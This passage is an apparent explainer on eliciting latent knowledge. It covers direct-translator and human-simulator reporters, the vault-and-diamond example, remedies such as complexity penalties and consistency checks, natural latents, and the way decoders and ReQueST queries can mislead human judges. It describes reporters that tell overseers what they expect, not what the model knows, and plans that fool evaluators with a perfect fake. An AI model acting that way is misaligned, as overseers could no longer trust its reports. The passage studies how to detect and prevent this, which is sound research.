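| A thief carries the diamond out in full view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
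| A thief tapes a crooked photo over the lens | A crooked photo of a diamond | No | No |
| A thief leaves a perfect fake | A diamond | No | Yes |
| A hacked camera shows an empty pedestal | An empty pedestal | Yes | No |

If the training data contain only cases like the first three, both reporters have the same loss, so the labels don't determine which one training produces. If people mislabel some cases, the human simulator fits better because it reproduces their mistakes.

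The direct translator can also be wrong, because the predictor may be wrong. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a truthful answer, which matches the world, from an honest one, which matches the model's best guess. A readout used to check a robot's plan should be honest, even if the rollout is wrong.

### Two Bayesian networks

Christiano and colleagues make the problem precise by assuming that the predictor and the person each reason with a Bayesian network. The predictor fixes the variables for the video so far and the planned actions, then computes probabilities for everything else, including the rest of the video. The person does the same with different variables.

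For example, the predictor's network might have a variable for what is at each point in the vault. The person's network might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a thief's bag". The direct translator finds the point where the diamond is and looks up which value of the person's location variable includes that point. The human simulator ignores the predictor's variables for the vault and runs the person's network on the video.

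Suppose a plan includes a step that people don't understand, and the predictor gives a probability of 0.9 that this step swaps the diamond for a perfect fake. The video shows a diamond either way, so the direct translator reports a probability of 0.1 that the real diamond is there. A person who thinks the plan is harmless might start with a probability of 0.99, and believe that a stolen diamond would leave a convincing fake behind only 5% of the time. After watching the video, this person's probability is

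$$\frac{0.99 \times 1}{0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 0.05} = 0.9995$$

The human simulator reports this number, although the predictor's own state says that the diamond has probably gone.

The problem remains with a structured model, because the structure doesn't determine which variables the reporter uses. The variables of a network learned from video have no names, and training the reporter on people's answers doesn't guarantee that it will use the variables that correspond to the diamond.

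Real predictors are unlikely to be tidy Bayesian networks. Christiano and colleagues use such networks because they want a training method that works whatever form the predictor takes, so one plausible counterexample is enough to reject a method. They also doubt that a messier predictor would be easier to translate. Rejecting methods over a single counterexample helps find weaknesses, but it doesn't show how often a method would fail in practice.

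### Labels from better-informed judges

An obvious remedy is to get labels from someone who knows more than the person watching the video. A trusted operator could run the vault, try to fool the observer, and then say what really happened. Suppose people could find 100 flaws in the camera's software, and the operator exploits flaw 9. The observer thinks only of flaws 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that nothing is wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer would get this case wrong in training.

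But a reporter could imitate a person who checks all 100 flaws. This reporter would fit the operator's labels and still fail on a plan that exploits a property of transistors nobody knows about.

AI assistants could teach people enough about the world to label such cases too. Christiano and colleagues object that training a predictor to capture a regularity may be much easier than getting people to understand it. People could also adopt whichever network predicts best, but that network may have no variable for a diamond, in which case they couldn't use it to answer questions about one. Christiano and colleagues call this difference between the model's concepts and people's an ontology mismatch.

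In robotics, a physical simulator can replace the operator by simulating accidents that the camera misses and providing the correct labels, as it does for narrator-trained translators. This is well worth doing, but it covers only the kinds of accident that someone thought to simulate and that the simulator can represent.

### Restricting the reporter

Other remedies keep the same labels but make the human simulator harder to learn. A penalty on complexity might favor the direct translator, because imitating a person requires a model of everything the person might consider, while translating "diamond" requires only that one concept. But the human simulator stays the same size as the predictor grows. If imitating a person takes a million parameters, translating from a small predictor may take fewer. Translating from one that tracks individual atoms may take more, in which case the penalty would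 favor the human simulator.

A penalty on computing time is more promising, because the direct translator can reuse calculations the predictor has already done. Christiano and colleagues object that imitating a person may also be quick on the questions used in training. They leave open whether anyone could design questions hard enough to give the direct translator the advantage.

One could also reward the reporter for using variables that the predictor computes early. The human simulator needs the finished video, while the direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed the diamond's location. This fails if a thief tampers with the camera first and steals the diamond only if nobody will notice. The predictor may compute that people will be fooled before it computes whether the theft happens, and a reporter rewarded for using early variables could answer "yes" based on the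 first result alone.

Another idea is to attach the reporter to a different predictor. A direct translator should produce nonsense, because the variables it relies on mean something else in the new predictor. A human simulator needs only the video and should keep working, so training could penalize reporters that work with many predictors. But a human simulator could pass this test by checking for a few features of its own predictor and giving nonsense answers when they are missing.

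Consistency checks compare a reporter's answers across situations. For example, two plans may be almost identical, except that the edge of a fake screen is visible in only one. If the reporter mentions tampering only for that plan, it is probably imitating a viewer. One objection is that a reporter can learn to give answers that look consistent to people. Christiano and colleagues consider this objection far from watertight, since keeping up a consistent false story across many situations might take more computation than translating the model's state.

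Friedl and colleagues proved a general version of this problem. They call a reporter that predicts the judge's verdict an evaluation simulator, because the judge may not be a person. If the judge makes mistakes in training that a model can learn, every reporter that does as well as possible under all conditions is an evaluation simulator. If the judge makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an evaluation simulator.

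The second result applies to any training method that doesn't distinguish between reporters that perform equally well in training, so it doesn't cover methods that favor some reporters for their internal workings, as the penalties on complexity and computing time do. It shows that an evaluation simulator is possible but not how likely it is. Friedl and colleagues assume that the model and the people share the same set of variables, so ontology mismatch is an additional difficulty.

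### Why models might share people's concepts

The simplest hope is that training will find the direct translator by default. The predictor has to work out what is happening in the vault to predict the video, so using that work may be the most natural way to answer questions. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible. In 2021, Christiano estimated about a 50% chance that some method would work in every case and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. Friedl and colleagues still treated the problem as unsolved in 2026.

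*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives reasons to expect models and people will often share concepts. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must already have a good idea of which things are likely to have names. Trained networks contain many features that people recognize, and researchers can often merge parts of different networks, which suggests that the networks represent things in similar ways.

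The orbit models in the previous section only partly support this hope, because one represented the ellipse but another produced meaningless formulas for the force.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove when a translation must exist. Suppose Alice and Bob have different models that make the same predictions about two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each model has a hidden variable that explains everything the two observations have in common. This condition is called mediation:

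$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

Alice wants to be sure that her variable $\Lambda_A$ can be computed from Bob's variable $\Lambda_B$, whatever Bob's turns out to be. This holds exactly when her variable also satisfies redundancy, which means that either observation alone is enough to determine it:

$$H(\Lambda_A \mid X_1) = H(\Lambda_A \mid X_2) = 0$$

Here $H$ is the remaining uncertainty in bits, and a fair coin flip has one bit. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent. The temperature of a gas is approximately a natural latent, because you can measure it from any sizable portion of the gas, and once you know it, measuring one portion gives you no more information about distant portions.

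If each observation alone determines Alice's variable, the two observations share that information. Bob's variable must contain everything they share, so it determines Alice's. Conversely, Bob might use $X_1$ or $X_2$ as his variable. To guarantee a translation in either case, Alice needs a variable that each observation determines alone.

The theorem also holds approximately. If Bob's variable explains everything the observations share, and each observation leaves at most $\epsilon$ bits of uncertainty about Alice's variable, then Bob's variable leaves at most $2\epsilon$ bits. In one of the paper's examples, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. The same side nearly always comes up more often in both batches, and $\epsilon$ is 0.058 bits. Anyone whose model includes the coin's bias can therefore work out the more common side with at most 0.12 bits of uncertainty.

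This result is encouraging for things that show up repeatedly in what the model observes. One of Wentworth and Lorell's examples applies directly to rollouts. If part of a system's state stays the same over many steps while the rest gets scrambled, the lasting part should be approximately a natural latent between the first and last states. The number of glasses on a table might be one such part.

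The theorem guarantees much less about hidden events. Suppose the two observations are photographs of the vault, and a perfect fake has replaced the diamond in one case out of 1,000. The photographs look the same either way, so each leaves 0.011 bits of uncertainty about whether the diamond is real, and the theorem allows Bob's model to leave up to 0.023 bits. A model with no concept of a fake leaves 0.011 bits, so it satisfies the guarantee even though it has nothing to translate.

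Training may also fail to find a translation that exists. Wentworth and Lorell point out that two people would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

### Testing reporters where the labels are wrong

The two kinds of reporter give different answers only when the video would mislead people, so those are the cases to test. Similar experiments with language models give some reason for optimism. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), researchers trained a strong language model on a weaker model's labels, some of which were wrong. They sorted the examples by whether the weak model labeled them correctly and whether a strong model trained on correct labels got them right. On new examples, the model trained on weak labels behaved more like the strong model trained on correct labels than like the weak model.

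So a model doesn't have to copy its labeler's mistakes. But a weak model's mistakes may be irregular and hard to imitate, while a perfect fake fools every viewer in the same way. Friedl and colleagues' result about a fallible judge concerns exactly the mistakes that follow a learnable pattern.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a language model with judges of varying quality and telling it how good the oversight is. In use, the model has to answer as if an ideal evaluator were checking. This might bring out knowledge that no actual judge could have confirmed. But the model has to extrapolate beyond the best judge in its training data, and it could do so by imitating a slightly better-informed person. Christiano and colleagues raise the same objection to better labels.

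Here is how the test could work for a world model of a kitchen, using a simulator that records the true state:

1. Have people watch videos and answer whether a glass is still standing.
2. Train the reporter on latents paired with answers that the simulator confirms are correct.
3. Set aside the cases that people got wrong, such as a glass that fell behind a box.
4. Fit a probe to the true state, to check that the latents contain the answer in those cases.
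5. Compare the reporter's answers on those cases with the true state.

A reporter that is right in 90 of 100 such cases is behaving like a direct translator there, while one that is right in only 10 is behaving like a human simulator. If the probe in step 4 fails, the latents may not contain the answer, so the test can't distinguish the two.

A second reporter that receives only decoded video is a useful comparison, similar to the text-only control that Li and colleagues used for language models. If the reporter that receives latents does no better than the video-only reporter on the misleading cases, it isn't using the extra information in the latents.

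### Detail that the decoder invents

An image decoder can also show people what they expect to see, even when it is trained without human labels. A diffusion decoder turns random noise into an image step by step, and where the latent lacks a detail, it draws something sharp and plausible instead of a blur. If the latent doesn't record whether a glass is full, two images decoded from it may show a full glass and an empty one.

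To test what a representation encodes, Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021), in *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, trained diffusion decoders on the representations of several image encoders. They then generated many images from one representation, changing only the noise. They argued that the representation encoded what stayed the same across the images and not what varied. Images generated from the encoders' last layers varied a good deal in background and context, while those from an earlier layer stayed closer to the original. *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023), which introduced I-JEPA, uses the same method on predicted representations.

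To apply the test to step 5 of a rollout, one would save the latent, decode it about 20 times with different noise, and distrust any details that differ between the outputs. The latent has to stay fixed because new random seeds in the dynamics model would produce different possible futures, and the differences would then reflect those futures rather than details the decoder added.

Detail that doesn't change can still come from the decoder's habits. Suppose 98% of the glasses in the training images are upright, and the latent doesn't record whether this one is. A decoder that draws upright glasses at the same rate will do so in all 20 images with probability

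$$0.98^{20} = 0.67$$

Twenty matching images are therefore weak evidence that the model predicts an upright glass. A better check is to decode latents from real scenes in which the glass has fallen over. If the decoded images show those glasses upright too, the decoded image of step 5 doesn't show whether the model predicts a fall.

The wrong walls in the maze that Hansen and Wang's model redrew, and the boxes in LeWAM's rollouts, are examples of invented detail that could look the same every time. Hegde and colleagues used a plain convolutional decoder with no random input, so decoding the same latent again would give the same misplaced box. Their decoder also drew the T-shaped block in Push-T in the right place but blurred its angle, in both the real starting frames and the simulated ones, and this blur was more informative than the sharp box.

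Another check is to encode the decoded image again and compare the result with the original latent. For a simulated latent $\hat z$, encoder $E$ and decoder $D$, Hansen and Wang compute

$$u_r = \lVert \hat z - E(D(\hat z)) \rVert$$

A large value means the image and the latent don't match. The value also rises when a lot is moving, so it is divided by the typical change in the latent per step. On 9,000 held-out sequences of 24 frames, it tracked the actual error of the rollouts.

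Bordes and colleagues ran a similar check on their generated images. Among 50,000 candidates, the original image's representation was almost always the closest to the generated image's. But this check can't detect invented details that the encoder ignores. If the encoder gives full and empty glasses the same latent, an image showing the wrong one still passes. A small $u_r$ also doesn't show that the latent is right, because the decoder can faithfully draw the wrong maze if that is the maze the latent represents.

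Using one decoder for several models makes comparisons fairer. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez et al., 2026) decoded rollouts from robot world models with 0.3, 2 and 8 billion parameters that shared an encoder and a decoder. The larger models preserved objects and contacts much better. Because the decoder was the same, the improvement must have started with the predicted latents, but the decoder may still have supplied some of the detail in the best images.

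### Asking for judgments of simulated behavior

Invented detail matters more when people's judgments of decoded images become training data. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced ReQueST, which trains an agent this way. It generates trajectories with a world model, so a user can label events such as car crashes without a real one happening. The user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. ReQueST then fits a reward model to the labels, and the agent plans with that model.

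ReQueST searches for trajectories whose labels would be useful. It looks for four kinds: those on which several copies of the reward model disagree, those with high predicted reward, those with low predicted reward, and those unlike anything labeled so far. When observations are images, it searches over latent states $z$ and actions $a$, and a decoder turns the latents into the trajectory $\tau$ that the user judges:

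$$\max_{z,\,a}\; J(\tau) + \lambda \ln p(\tau)$$

$J$ measures how useful the labels would be, and $p$ is the world model's probability for the trajectory. A large $\lambda$ keeps the trajectory realistic. With $\lambda = 0$, the search can choose latents that don't follow from one another, and people may not be able to understand the results.

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST with simulated users, programs that labeled steps according to the true reward. In a navigation task with a trap, the reward model learned to recognize every unsafe state, and the agent never entered the trap. Agents trained on labels from real trajectories failed 75% of the time. The state in this task was just a position, so the result didn't depend on an image decoder. The method needed unrealistic queries because realistic ones rarely reached the trap.

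In a car-racing game with images, the opposite was true, and fully realistic trajectories worked best. The label depended on whether the car had driven onto a new patch of road, an old one or the grass. Reddy and colleagues trained their world model with Ha and Schmidhuber's approach, whose autoencoder had failed to reproduce the road tiles in the same game. If a decoder leaves out the tiles, a person can't tell a new patch from an old one. If it draws grass where the latent represents road, the person will label a good step as unsafe, and the reward model will learn from the incorrect label.

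*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022) applied ReQueST to a 3D environment, with real people taking over the labeling. The world model learned from 160 person-hours of safe exploration. People then spent 10 hours drawing curves tracking how well the agent was doing throughout each trajectory. The results showed that decoded rollouts could be clear enough for people to give useful feedback.

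In newer systems, such as the robot-arm controller in *DREAMSTEER*, a network often judges the decoded images. This is much faster than asking a person, but errors in the images can mislead a network as easily as they can mislead a person.

ReQueST's search for high predicted reward is a good way to find mistakes in the reward model, provided the user can see them. If the reward model assigns high reward to driving off the road, the user will see the car on the grass and correct it. In the vault, the same search could produce a plan that ends with a perfect fake. The user would see a diamond on the pedestal and label the plan "good".
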